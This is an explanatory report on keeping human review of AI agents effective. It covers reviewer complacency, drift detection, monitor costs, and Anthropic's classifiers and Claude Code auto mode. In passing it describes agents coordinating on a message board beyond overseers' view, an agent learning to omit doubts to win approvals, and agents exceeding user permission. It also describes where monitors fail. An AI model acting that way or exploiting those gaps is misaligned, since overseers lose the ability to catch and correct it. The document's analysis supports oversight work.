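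Each analyst used Claude Code to study a fictional advice programme for farms and recommend whether to expand it. They had to make four decisions, such as how to measure a farm's productivity, each with two defensible answers. A coin flip determined which answer the agent would favour. The agent argued honestly for that answer, without distorting the data, and the analysts didn't know it had been assigned a preference.

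The analysts chose the agent's answer 86% of the time. Chance alone would give 50%, so one can estimate how often the agent's preference was decisive. If it settled a share s of the decisions and the rest split evenly, then

s + (1 − s) / 2 = 0.86

which gives s = 0.72. On this estimate, the coin flip settled almost three-quarters of the decisions.

Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that, among analysts who had taken a side before the agent made its case, 60% switched when the agent disagreed with them, compared with 6% when it agreed. The agent had less influence on the final recommendation. 54% of analysts recommended expansion when the agent favoured it, compared with 36% when the agent leaned the other way. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* notes that this difference was not statistically significant by the usual threshold in the main analysis (p = 0.069).

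Both answers were reasonable and accepting a good argument is sensible, so following the agent was not a mistake here. A persuasive colleague might have had a similar effect, but the trial didn't include one for comparison. The trial shows that the agent's influence can be strong from the first session, but it lasted for only one task, so it can't show whether people become easier to influence over time. Commercial interest is less of a concern than in the experiment with paid testers, because the result is not especially flattering to Anthropic's product.

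The analysts were often unaware of the agent's influence or didn't mention it. Afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments when they justified their choices, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's.

For the refund shop, this makes reviewers' comments weaker evidence that they thought independently. A reviewer who writes "damage covered by section 4 of the policy" may have checked section 4 or copied the phrase from the second worker. Software that looks for drift in the language of comments would need the agents' text for comparison.

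The consequences are more serious when the agent is wrong. TecnoAndroid describes five experiments by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always say they didn't know. People who saw deliberately false AI suggestions admitted ignorance far less often. Their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Paying people for correct answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly.

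### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from research of this kind. They claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising agents wears down the abilities it requires. Their argument builds on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. When a machine takes over the routine work, people get less practice and lose track of the situation, but they remain responsible for the rare cases the machine can't handle, which are also the most difficult. As the machine improves, people become less prepared for these cases.

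In the refund system, reviewers who once assessed every claim themselves would know what a suspicious one looks like, but they might lose that skill after two years of reading the second worker's verdicts. New reviewers could be worse off, because they would never have learned it. Mitchell and colleagues are particularly worried about people who rely on AI while still learning a task, but they also cite studies in which experts relied on it too much, especially slightly outside their own field.

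Training agents on human approvals could make the problem worse. Developers often treat a person's approval as a sign that an agent did well, and may use it in training. A tired reviewer approves whatever is fluent and easy to skim, so training favours outputs like that, which reviewers then check even less carefully. For example, if the shop tuned its second worker on approvals, prompts that read "eligible under policy" might win more approvals than prompts that mention a doubt about the bank. The second worker would then learn to leave the doubt out, even though nobody intended it to deceive.

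The evidence for the full claim is still thin. Mitchell and colleagues draw on studies of automation, medicine and AI-assisted writing, along with developers' own reports that supervising coding agents is dulling. One study they cite found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but this doesn't show that people catch fewer harmful actions after a year of supervising agents. The GitHub study comes closest, but its results could reflect either worse reviewing or better code. Mitchell and colleagues call the feedback loop "potential" and cite no case in which training on careless approvals has made an agent's output harder to check.

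They consider the objection that people will adapt, as people learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns a document for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise as a plan unfolds. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't settle the matter, because people can also adapt by changing what they supervise.

Anthropic interprets its usage study as showing that effective oversight doesn't require approving every action, only being able to intervene when it matters, and it advises governments not to require approval of each step. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, connects the company's experience to cognitive systems engineering, a branch of safety research that emerged in the early 1980s. Researchers in that field hold that automation changes the kind of work people do rather than simply reducing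 it. Staff at Anthropic now build tools to keep track of their agents and monitor what the agents produce. According to Inc. Russia, the share of interactive sessions devoted to such work rose from 10% to 22%.

Prompting people to approve every command is poor protection if they catch only 13.6% of clearly dangerous ones, and Mitchell and colleagues agree that companies should save people's attention for decisions that need it. The two sides disagree about whether someone who no longer checks each step can still recognise when to step in.

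The usage study counts interruptions but not the occasions when somebody should have interrupted, so it doesn't show how often people fail to intervene when they should. Being able to intervene is also not enough. OpenAI's on-call staff could have stopped the evaluation on 27 June and knew that agents were using a message board, but they let it run. A supervisor watching the shop's live feed would notice a third worker that had frozen, but the double payment would look like any other payment.

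Anthropic's other solution is to have agents ask for help. Anthropic found that on the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. This can reduce the supervisor's burden, but only when the agent recognises that something is unclear. If the first worker overlooks the customer's remark about the bank, for example, it won't ask about it.

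### Protecting attention and skill

The remedy depends on the cause. If the agents have proved reliable, the shop can let more small refunds through without an approval prompt. If reviewers have too much to read, the shop needs fewer prompts or more reviewers. If repetition is the problem, adding reviewers will help only if each one sees fewer similar cases.

Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers so that nobody reviews too large a share of the agents' work, and having a second person inspect long runs of consecutive approvals. But such runs are common even among careful reviewers. A reviewer who rightly approves 99% of requests has a 37% chance of approving any given 100 in a row, so a long run is a reason to recheck a few cases, not evidence of carelessness.

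Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks and rotation to reduce fatigue, and regular work without AI to prevent loss of skill. They also suggest that people record their own view before seeing the agent's. In the shop, the reviewer would read the customer's letter and choose "pay", "refuse" or "unsure" before seeing the second worker's verdict. In the double-payment case, the reviewer would at least have seen the remark about the bank before the word "eligible".

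The trial with analysts suggests that recording a view first will be only a partial defence, because most of those who had already taken a side changed it when the agent disagreed. They had not formally written down a decision, though, and doing so might have made them firmer. The record would still be useful if reviewers gave way, because the shop could count how often they abandoned their first answer and check a sample of those cases to see whether that answer or the agent's was right.

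Mitchell and colleagues concede that people may dislike systems that make them rely less on AI, and they present their remedies as untested proposals. The shop could try some of them on a small scale. For example, once a month each reviewer might decide 50 finished cases from the original letters and order histories, with the agents' summaries and verdicts hidden. This would let reviewers practise the skill they are most likely to lose, and repeating it over a year would show whether they were losing it.

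## How can a change in reviewers be told apart from a change in the agents?

The refund shop's reviewers approve 80% of requests in January and 90% in June. The rise could be due to better agents, easier cases, or less careful reviewers.

The approval rate can't settle this because it depends on three quantities at once. Luo and Gao (2026), in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, give a formula that works for human reviewers as well as automated judges:

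rejection rate = f + (d − f) × p

Here p is the share of requests that deserve refusal, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. Suppose 200 of 1,000 requests deserve refusal in January (p = 20%), mostly for ordinary mistakes such as a wrong amount. If d is 80% and f is 5%, reviewers reject 5% + (80% − 5%) × 20% = 20% of all requests. The rejection rate could fall to 10% by June in two different ways.

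| Per 1,000 requests | January | June, if the agents improved | June, if the reviewers relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty requests | 200 | 67 | 200 |
| Faulty requests rejected | 160 | 53 | 80 |
| Sound requests rejected | 40 | 47 | 20 |
| Approval rate | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Faulty requests approved | 40 | 14 | 120 |

Luo and Gao point out that the measured rate tracks the true one only while d and f stay the same. They recommend re-estimating both after any change to the product, the traffic, the guidelines or the judge. But people's habits can change without any such event, so the shop also needs checks that don't depend on knowing when something has changed.

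### Comparing reviewers with their own past

A team's approval rate changes when people join or leave, even if no individual changes. Comparing each reviewer with their own earlier decisions avoids this problem.

In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied an agent that conducts job interviews by video. From March to August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches. One reviewer scored interviews in every batch, and a stricter colleague joined in May. Raw scores rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month, compared with 0.102 after adjusting for who scored the interviews. The stricter reviewer's arrival had therefore hidden nearly all of the improvement.

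The adjustment treats each score as a sum:

score = agent's level in that batch + reviewer's severity + chance

Two people who score interviews from the same batch are judging the same agent, so a consistent gap between their scores comes from the reviewers, provided neither gets the harder interviews. The gap here averaged 0.79 standard deviations. The scores of anyone who reviews two batches can then be used to estimate how much the agent changed between those batches. The method works only if reviewers overlap, so the shop should regularly give some requests to two people.

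How strict a reviewer is depends on what they are judging, so one correction per reviewer isn't enough. The stricter reviewer scored the agent's response delays 1.40 standard deviations lower than the colleague did, but the structure of its conversations only 0.13 lower. Yet the same reviewer was less likely to flag a critical failure. The shop would therefore need to adjust each reviewer's scores separately for each type of request.

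If both reviewers had relaxed at the same pace, this method would have misclassified the change as an improvement in the agent. Zhang and Esposito acknowledge this and look for further evidence in data that didn't pass through the reviewers. Support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical problems. Complaints may not reveal double refunds, so the shop could count duplicate payments in its bank records instead.

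As another check, Yu and colleagues looked at people in their GitHub study who had reviewed several agents. Among these reviewers, approval rose by about 9 percentage points each for Codex, Copilot and Devin. If only one agent had improved, the increases should have differed, so their similarity suggests that the reviewers changed. But all of these agents were updated during the period and may have improved together. Approval of a fourth agent, Cursor, fell by about 10 points, but that figure is based on very little data.

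### Adjusting for the type of case

The shop can next check whether the cases became easier. Its requests are for small or large refunds, and small ones are more common in June.

| | Share of requests, January | Approved, January | Share of requests, June | Approved, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Small refunds** | 50% | 85% | 70% | 93% |
| **Large refunds** | 50% | 75% | 30% | 83% |
| **All** | 100% | 80% | 100% | 90% |

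If June had kept January's mix, its approval rate would have been 0.5 × 93% + 0.5 × 83%, or 88%. The change in mix therefore explains 2 of the 10 points and leaves the other 8 unexplained.

The shop can adjust only for differences that it records. Zhang and Esposito knew that the share of interviews for software jobs had risen from 17% to 27% between March and May, but they couldn't adjust for it because the scored recordings didn't identify the job. The categories should also describe the case as it arrived, for example by the amount claimed or the number of items. If the agents had improved by writing clearer summaries, adjusting for the length of the first worker's summary would remove part of the improvement that the shop wants to measure.

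### Recording every version

A dated list of changes helps the shop work out what happened on the day a rate jumped. The list should include changes to the agents' model, prompts, tools and settings, to the reviewers' instructions and approval screen layout, and to the refund policy, which affects both groups. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) recommends marking each scored interaction with the version of the policy in force at the time, so that later readers don't judge an old decision by a new rule.

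Such a list is rarely complete. The firm in Zhang and Esposito's study logged three releases of its interview agent that could have affected behaviour, yet most of the measured change happened between releases. The largest jump, 0.34 standard deviations, came in late May, seven weeks after the previous release. Somebody may have changed a setting outside the code repository, the mix of candidates may have shifted, or the provider may have updated the model without changing its name. A provider's dated snapshot is safer than a general model name, which may refer to different models over time.

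Zhang and Esposito also estimate how quickly an evaluation goes out of date. The unexplained movement had a standard deviation of 0.086 in a typical week. This grows with the square root of time, so after five weeks it reaches 0.086 × √5, or 0.19. With the uncertainty of the last evaluation included, that is about as large as the change around the firm's biggest release (0.20). After roughly five weeks without an evaluation, the firm could therefore no longer tell whether a change of that size had happened. The estimate ranges from 1 to 21 weeks because 14 batches are too few to measure the rate of movement precisely. Most of the movement also came in a few jumps, so the uncertainty wouldn't grow this smoothly.

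When the shop introduces a new model, it can avoid much of the guesswork by running the old and new versions together for a few weeks. The software sends each case to one version at random and doesn't tell reviewers which. If reviewers become less strict during those weeks, they do so for both versions, so any difference in approval comes from the agents.

### Showing people the same item twice

Most changes don't come with such an experiment, but the shop can instead keep the work the same and see whether reviewers' judgement of it changes.

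Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers to rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Each round included six ideas from an AI system and one from a published paper. The published idea was the same both times, though the researchers didn't know it would return. After the first round, the team tuned the AI system to the researchers' ratings. Its next ideas scored 0.29 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10, but the repeated idea also rose, by 0.44 points. After the team subtracted each person's shift on the repeated idea, the AI system's gain became a loss of 0.16, with a range from −0.77 to 0.45.

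The rise on the unchanged idea could also be chance, since its range (−0.12 to 1.01) includes zero, and the study doesn't establish that the researchers became more generous. With only one repeated idea per person, the team couldn't tell improvement from drift. One person's rating of that idea would have had to move by about 4.4 points before anyone could be confident that the person's view had changed. The shop would need many repeated cases, disguised so that reviewers don't remember their first answers.

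### A panel that doesn't know the dates

The shop can also have a new panel judge requests from both periods. It draws 400 requests at random from January and 400 from June, removes the dates and the original decisions, and shuffles the requests. The panel then decides all 800.

| | January requests | June requests | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers at the time | 80% approved | 90% approved | +10 points |
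| Fresh panel | 80% approved | 84% approved | +4 points |
| Difference | 0 points | 6 points | +6 points |

The panel uses one standard throughout, so its 4-point rise reflects a change in the agents' work. The remaining 6 points reflect a change in the reviewers, who in June approved requests they would probably have refused in January.

The 4 points still include the effects of both better agents and easier cases. To separate the two, the shop can rerun the January cases with the June version of the agents and add the results to the panel's pile. If the panel approves 82% of these, the agents account for 2 points and the easier cases for the other 2, which would match the calculation from the mix of refunds.

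The panel can separate changes in the agents' work from changes in the reviewers only if it sees the same evidence as the original reviewers, applies the same version of the refund policy to every request, and can't tell which period a request comes from. A new model may have a distinctive writing style that reveals the period, so the shop could ask panel members to guess the date of each request. If they guess much better than chance, they aren't blind to the period.

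The panel doesn't have to be exactly as strict as the January reviewers. If it approved 70% of the old requests and 74% of the new ones, the split would still be 4 points for the agents and 6 for the reviewers. But when the work improves, the panel's approval rate does have to rise as much as theirs would, and an unhurried panel's rate may rise more. In Luo and Gao's formula, a change in the share of faulty requests changes the approval rate by d − f times as much. Suppose d − f is 0.9 for the panel and 0.6 for the January reviewers. The improvement that raised the panel's rate by 4 points would have raised theirs by only 4 × 0.6 / 0.9, or 2.7 points, so the reviewers' share of the change would be 7.3 points instead of 6.

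The panel's 4-point improvement could also be due to chance. With 400 requests from each period, its margin of error is about 5 points either way, so the shop couldn't be sure that the work had improved. It could reasonably conclude that its reviewers had changed, since the estimate of that change runs from about 1 to 11 points. Narrowing the panel's margin of error to 2 points would take about 2,800 requests from each period.

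### Using a model as the fixed judge

A language model can judge thousands of requests more cheaply than a panel can. Zheng (2026), in *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?*, used this approach to study how people review papers for ICLR, a large AI conference. The data included 81,850 machine reviews of papers submitted from 2018 to 2025. One family of models wrote all of these reviews with the same prompt over a few months in 2025, so the machine's standard was the same for papers from every year.

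Human reviewers used to favour abstracts with complex general vocabulary. In 2018–2020, an abstract near the top of the range of complexity scored 0.075 standard deviations higher than a typical one, but by 2023–2025 the advantage had shrunk to 0.002. In the machine's scores, the advantage was 0.109 in the early years and 0.094 in the late ones. If the papers had caused the human change, the machine's scores should have shifted similarly, so Zheng concludes that the reviewers changed. The study doesn't show whether they became better judges. Also, for some papers, the machine read a later version than the reviewers had seen.

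The machine can be inaccurate for this purpose, as long as its errors stay the same from year to year. The shop would have to store a downloadable model with its prompt and settings, because a provider may update a hosted model at any time. The shop would also have to watch for false improvements, a problem that Zheng's results illustrate. If the June agents write more polished prompts than the January agents did, a fixed model that rewards polish will score the June prompts higher even if they are otherwise no better.

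If the shop does rely on a provider's model, it can monitor the judge with a set of old cases that people have labelled. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, has the current judge rescore such cases at regular intervals. The cases and labels never change, so a lasting shift in the scores must come from the judge. When Li switched the judge to a different model version, the method attributed the shift to the judge in all 60 runs. When Li made the judge's instructions stricter, it did so in 110 of 120 runs in which the main monitor was contaminated.

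The next step depends on how the judge has changed. According to *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a simple correction works only if the new judge is uniformly stricter or more lenient. If it ranks the cases differently, the shop has to score the old ones again. If it no longer separates good cases from bad ones, the shop shouldn't use it.

### How many seeded tests it takes

A panel compares two periods after the fact, but seeded tests can reveal a change in reviewers while it is happening, because the right answer is known in advance. The shop should make planted refunds resemble real ones. It should also save each one with the agents' original wording, so that a new version of the agents can't make the same test easier or harder.

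The number of tests needed in each period depends on how small a change the shop wants to detect. A standard formula is

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the detection rates before and after the change, and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real change. For a fall from 80% to 60%, the formula gives 82 tests. A reviewer who gets two a day needs 41 working days to complete them, and the shop also needs 82 tests from before the fall.

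| Detection falls from 80% to | Tests per period | One reviewer, 2 a day | Whole team, 20 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 39 | 20 working days | 2 working days |
| 60% | 82 | 41 working days | 5 working days |
| 70% | 294 | 147 working days | 15 working days |
| 75% | 1,094 | 547 working days | 55 working days |

Figures for a team of ten reviewers are available ten times sooner than figures for each reviewer, but they can hide one person's decline. If one reviewer's rate fell from 80% to 20% and the other nine stayed at 80%, the team's rate would only drop to 74%.

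The formula assumes that the shop compares two periods once. A manager who repeats the test every morning until something turns up has far more than a 5% chance of a false alarm. Li simulated this for an automated judge, repeating the test on a rolling window after each new score. The test raised an alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

### A running score for each reviewer

Hospitals have the same problem when they monitor surgeons, because they want to notice a decline quickly without being misled by a few bad weeks. One of their tools is the cumulative-sum chart, which updates a score after every operation. For seeded tests, the rule is:

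new score = old score + 0.69 after a miss, or old score − 0.29 after a catch, but never below zero

The two numbers come from comparing a reviewer who catches 60% of tests with one who catches 80%. The weaker reviewer misses tests twice as often (40% against 20%), and the natural logarithm of 2 is 0.69. The weaker reviewer also catches tests three-quarters as often, and the natural logarithm of 0.75 is −0.29.

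If the score starts at zero, a miss, two catches and two more misses take it to 0.69, 0.40, 0.11, 0.80 and 1.49. The chart signals when the score reaches 3, which takes at least five misses. *Debate*, a comparison of methods for monitoring surgeons, explains why the score can't go below zero. Without that floor, a long run of good results would push the score far below zero, and it would have to climb back up before the chart could signal a later decline.

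After detection falls to 60%, the score rises by an average of 0.4 × 0.69 − 0.6 × 0.29, or about 0.105 per test. Dividing the threshold of 3 by 0.105 suggests a signal after roughly 29 tests. The signal comes somewhat sooner because the floor keeps catches from pushing the score below zero. If the score starts at zero, the signal takes about 23 tests on average, or 12 working days at two tests a day.

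The chart also gives false alarms. A reviewer who still catches 80% will reach a score of 3 by chance about once every 275 tests. Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer but delays real ones.

| Threshold | Average tests to notice a fall to 60% | Average tests between false alarms | False alarms in a team of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 14 | About 80 | One every 4 working days |
| 3 | About 23 | About 275 | One every 14 working days |
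| 4 | About 32 | About 800 | One every 40 working days |

*Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* describes the same trade-off for surgeons. Raising the shop's threshold from 3 to 4 delays detection by about five working days but removes two-thirds of the false alarms, which is probably worthwhile with ten reviewers. Even then, a signal should lead to a quick check, such as rechecking 50 of the reviewer's recent approvals, before anyone draws conclusions about them.

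This chart is also tuned to a large fall in detection. If detection drops only to 70%, the average change per test is almost zero, and the chart may take much longer to signal. To look for smaller declines, the shop would have to recalculate both numbers for 70% detection and accept a chart that signals more slowly.

Tests also vary in difficulty, just as surgeons' patients vary in risk. *Debate* gives a version of the chart that adjusts for this:

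after a miss, add ln[R / (1 − m + R × m)]; after a catch, add ln[1 / (1 − m + R × m)]

Here m is the usual probability of missing that test, and R is the factor by which the odds of a miss must rise for the shop to want to detect it. With m = 20% and R = 8/3, the formulas again give 0.69 and −0.29. For an easy test that people miss 5% of the time, a miss adds 0.90 and a catch subtracts 0.08. For a hard test that they miss half the time, a miss adds 0.37 and a catch subtracts 0.61. Without this adjustment, a batch of hard tests would look like a decline in the reviewers' performance.

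### Looking for drift in reviewers' comments

Seeded tests take time, so a company might prefer to detect drift from the comments that reviewers already write. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, tried this in September with 10,104 comments on agents' code. The comments come from the same 400 reviewers and 11,429 reviews as the earlier GitHub study, so the rise in approvals that the paper reports doesn't independently confirm the earlier result.

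The new analysis also shows that approval rose gradually. A straight line fitted the data better than a series of sudden steps, so a company that watches only for jumps could miss this kind of change.

Yu, Liu and Zhang expected reviewers' comments to become less informative as the reviewers gained experience. They measured the variety of words, the unpredictability of the wording, references to specific code, and whether the reviewer asked for something to be done. They found no clear trend in any of the four measures, even when they left out short comments.

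Sentence embeddings gave a weak signal. They turn each comment into a list of numbers so that comments with similar meanings lie close together. The mean distance between a reviewer's average early comment and average late comment was 0.444, compared with 0.330 after each reviewer's comments were shuffled at random.

This shows that people's comments changed over time, but the reason could be the code they were reviewing. Someone who reviews a payment page in spring and a search tool in summer will write about different things, and shuffling the comments removes that pattern too. Yu and colleagues also found that the mix of topics changed with experience. Comparing only comments on similar code would better test whether the reviewers had changed.

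They then trained a classifier to judge whether five consecutive comments came from the later half of a person's sequence. They scored it with F1, which combines precision and detection rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

The classifier's F1 score was 0.74. A rule that always answers "late" would score 0.71, because 55% of the examples were late, which gives the rule a precision of 55% and a detection rate of 100%. The classifier does learn something, since its average accuracy across early and late examples is just over 60%, compared with 50% for the fixed rule. But "late" refers only to a comment's place in the sequence. Nobody checked whether the reviewers had become less careful by then, so the result doesn't support using the classifier to detect habituation.

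The comments also don't seem to give early warning. Yu and colleagues tested whether changes in approval helped predict later changes in language, or the other way round. Approval helped predict how often comments referred to specific code, and only this result held up after they corrected for the number of tests. No language measure reliably predicted approval. If the pattern holds elsewhere, reviewers would already be approving more by the time their comments changed.

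## How much monitoring is worth its cost in money and reviewers' time?

Seeded tests, panels, running scores and ordinary review all take time. A company can spend more on monitoring its agents than their mistakes would cost. For the refund shop, reviewers' time is by far the largest expense. Automated checks can save much of that time, but some harmful actions then get through, and the shop learns less about its agents and its reviewers.

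### Where the money and time go

Srikumar and Nguyen list logging, computation for the monitors, engineering, and human review as costs of monitoring agents. Any check that runs before an action also delays that action.

Storage is cheap for a company as small as the shop. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded every file and network operation behind coding agents' commands, and the typical command produced 62.5 kilobytes of records. At that rate, the shop's 10,000 daily actions would fill about 230 gigabytes a year. If storage costs two cents per gigabyte each month, keeping a year's records would cost less than $5 a month. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that logging everything would be impractical for a bank, but they include the cost of processing the data. Making the records searchable, restricting access and deleting them on time probably costs more than the disk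 space.

The computation for a monitor is also affordable. In tests by Wu and colleagues, a language model that checked each command cost 1.9 cents per programming task. If a refund case cost the same, the shop would pay $19 a day for 1,000 cases. The median check took 3.2 seconds. Checking all ten or so actions would add about half a minute to a case that now takes 19 seconds, while checking only the payment would add about three seconds.

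Engineering costs are harder to estimate. As one indication, people spent more than 1,700 hours, about a year's work for one person, trying to defeat a recent set of Anthropic's classifiers. A small shop would do better to rent a tested monitor and put its own effort into the refund policy and the approval screen.

If reviewers spend two minutes on each of the 1,000 approval prompts, the work takes 33 hours a day in total. At $30 an hour, that costs $1,000 a day, about 50 times as much as the automated check.

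### How Anthropic made its classifiers cheaper

The best-documented savings in monitoring costs come from classifiers that stop Anthropic's models from helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate on ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the successor adds about 1% and refuses 0.05% of harmless queries.

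Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, explain how they got there. They first had a small model screen every conversation and pass only suspicious ones to a larger model. The cost of such an arrangement is

cost per conversation = cost of first check + share passed on × cost of second check

The small model cost about a third as much as the large one and passed about 10% of the traffic on to it, so the total was 0.33 + 0.10, or 43% of the cost of using the large model for everything. The small model accounted for 77% of that total, so making the large model cheaper would have saved little. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the small model with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the main model already computes while it writes.

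Testing showed no measurable loss of robustness. Testers found two serious weaknesses in the single large classifier, five in the first two-stage version and one in the final system, but they made a different number of attempts on each, and the counts are too small to rank the three.

The 1% figure doesn't apply to the refund shop, because a probe needs access to the model's internal numbers, which a company that rents a model usually doesn't have. The shop can still use a cheap model to screen actions before an expensive one checks them, but any harmful action the cheap model misses won't reach the expensive one.

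A second stage can also miss harmful actions by dismissing correct alerts. Anthropic published error rates for the two-stage check that approves actions in Claude Code. The company measured false alarms on 10,000 ordinary actions and misses on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. The table applies those rates to the shop's 10,000 daily actions, assuming a person spends four minutes on each alert.

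| | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Alerts a day | Harmful actions flagged | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 858 | 9.3 of 10 | 57 hours |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 48 | 8.3 of 10 | 3 hours |

The second stage would make the shop miss one more harmful action a day but save 54 hours of reading. Without it, reviewers would need more time to read the alerts than to read all 1,000 approval prompts.

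Giving a monitor less to read can waste more time than it saves, for the same reason. OpenAI found that automated code review was fastest when the model received only the changed lines. But a model that could also open the rest of the code and run it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms, which saves reviewers' time.

### What sampling misses

A company can also record less. Srikumar and Nguyen point to network security, where engineers may log only one packet in 1,000. This works for measuring traffic, because a large transfer consists of many thousands of packets and some will fall into the sample. But a double refund is a single event. If the shop keeps a random share of its cases, then

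chance of missing every harmful case = (1 − share kept)ⁿ

where n is the number of harmful cases.

| Harmful cases | Missed entirely by a 1% sample | Missed entirely by a 10% sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 90% |
| 10 (one day) | 90% | 35% |
| 70 (one week) | 49% | Less than 0.1% |
| 300 (one month) | 5% | Almost never |

A 1% sample will probably reveal within a month that some harmful cases exist, but it will almost never include the case a particular customer complains about.

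The software also has to keep or discard each trace as a whole. If each agent's software chose its own 1% of steps, the seven steps of the damaged-items case would almost never all be kept. The traceparent line prevents this by carrying the decision with the request. But the software then decides at the start of the case, before anything suspicious can have happened.

The software can instead hold each trace in temporary storage until the case ends, and keep the full text only if the monitor flagged something or a tool returned an error. This saves the most space relative to the useful evidence lost, provided the monitor flags the right cases. If the monitor doesn't flag the double payment, the software deletes the evidence, and the shop has nothing to examine when it discovers the missing money weeks later. The shop would also have no ordinary cases to compare with the suspicious ones.

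Adding a random sample of unflagged cases restores the comparison but finds few of the monitor's misses. If a monitor misses one harmful action a day, a 1% sample would include a miss only about once every 100 days. Seeded tests measure the monitor's detection rate much faster.

Disk space is cheap, so the shop can keep the identifiers, times and sizes for every action, and the full text for every payment. It can delete the text of routine look-ups sooner. A daily count of entries might have exposed the message board at OpenAI, and that count requires data from every run but none of the text.

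### Checking after the action

Review after the fact delays nobody, and reviewers can do it when they have time. It works only if someone can undo the damage.

Wu and colleagues tested YoloFS, a system that gives an agent a summary of its file changes after each command and leaves the same agent to decide whether to reverse them. Among tasks in which tools secretly deleted or overwrote a file, 35.3% ended in harm with YoloFS, compared with 71.6% without any approval. In a broader set that included leaked passwords, 21.2% ended in harm with YoloFS and 19.7% without any approval, so reversal brought no measurable benefit. Reversing file changes can't undo the leak of a password. The comparison is rough because the two conditions used different software around the agent.

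The shop can make some actions reversible by delaying them. If it holds each refund for an hour before instructing the bank, a slow monitor or a busy reviewer can still cancel the payment, and most customers won't notice the delay. It can also hold replies to customers for a few minutes.

### Reading 1,000 requests or 109 alerts

Suppose the shop stops showing reviewers every approval prompt and shows them only the actions its monitor flags. The monitor catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, so reviewers get 109 alerts a day. At four minutes per alert, review takes about 7 hours a day instead of 33. For a team of ten, that is 44 minutes each instead of 3 hours and 20 minutes.

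The number of harmful actions stopped depends on how carefully reviewers read. The table compares reviewers who catch 90% of the harmful items they are shown with reviewers who catch 13.6%, the rate among Anthropic's 1,053 paid testers.

| Arrangement | Reading time a day | Stopped if reviewers catch 90% | Stopped if reviewers catch 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People read all 1,000 requests | 33 hours | 9.0 of 10 | 1.4 of 10 |
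| People read 109 alerts | 7 hours | 8.1 of 10 | 1.2 of 10 |
| Software blocks whatever the monitor flags | None | 9.0 of 10 | 9.0 of 10 |

If reviewers are equally careful with both queues, reading every request always stops slightly more harmful actions. The extra 26 hours prevent 0.9 harmful actions, so preventing each one takes 29 hours, or about $870. That is too much to spend on preventing an $80 double refund, but it may be reasonable for preventing the exposure of a customer's address.

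The main argument for alerts is that people are probably less careful when they have to read every request. If the monitor catches 90% of harmful requests and reviewers catch 90% of those it flags, together they catch 81%, so reading everything is better only if reviewers catch more than 81% that way. With alerts, reviewers have twice as long for each item, and 8% of the items are harmful instead of 1%, which should make them readier to object because of the prevalence effect. But the paid testers missed most dangerous commands even early in their sessions, so a shorter queue alone is unlikely to raise anyone's catch rate from 13.6% to 90%. A company could test which approach catches more by giving the same reviewers each queue in turn, with seeded tests in both.

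The shop could save even more by running the monitor only on the 1,000 actions that used to need approval. The monitor would then raise about 19 alerts, which take little more than an hour to review. In this example it would still catch as many harmful actions, but only because all ten are among those 1,000.

Blocking actions without human review looks best in the table, but it also stops 100 harmless actions a day. Unless the shop's agents can find another way to finish a case, some customers would wait for refunds they are owed.

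### Automated approval in Claude Code

Anthropic has chosen automatic blocking for most actions in Claude Code. On 14 August 2026, a setting called auto mode became the default for new sessions on three of its subscription plans. By 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

In auto mode, fixed rules let the agent read files and edit the project it is working on. The two-stage model check covers all other actions, such as running shell commands and contacting outside services. When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

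Anthropic ran auto mode's check on the same 1,053 planted commands it had shown the testers. Auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers rejected only six that auto mode had allowed, so adding their review would have raised the total only to 943 (89.6%).

The planted commands were clearly dangerous, and the check does worse on less obvious harm. It missed 17% of real cases, but there were only 52 of them, so the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. A request to "clean up" a piece of work, for instance, doesn't authorise the agent to erase the work's history.

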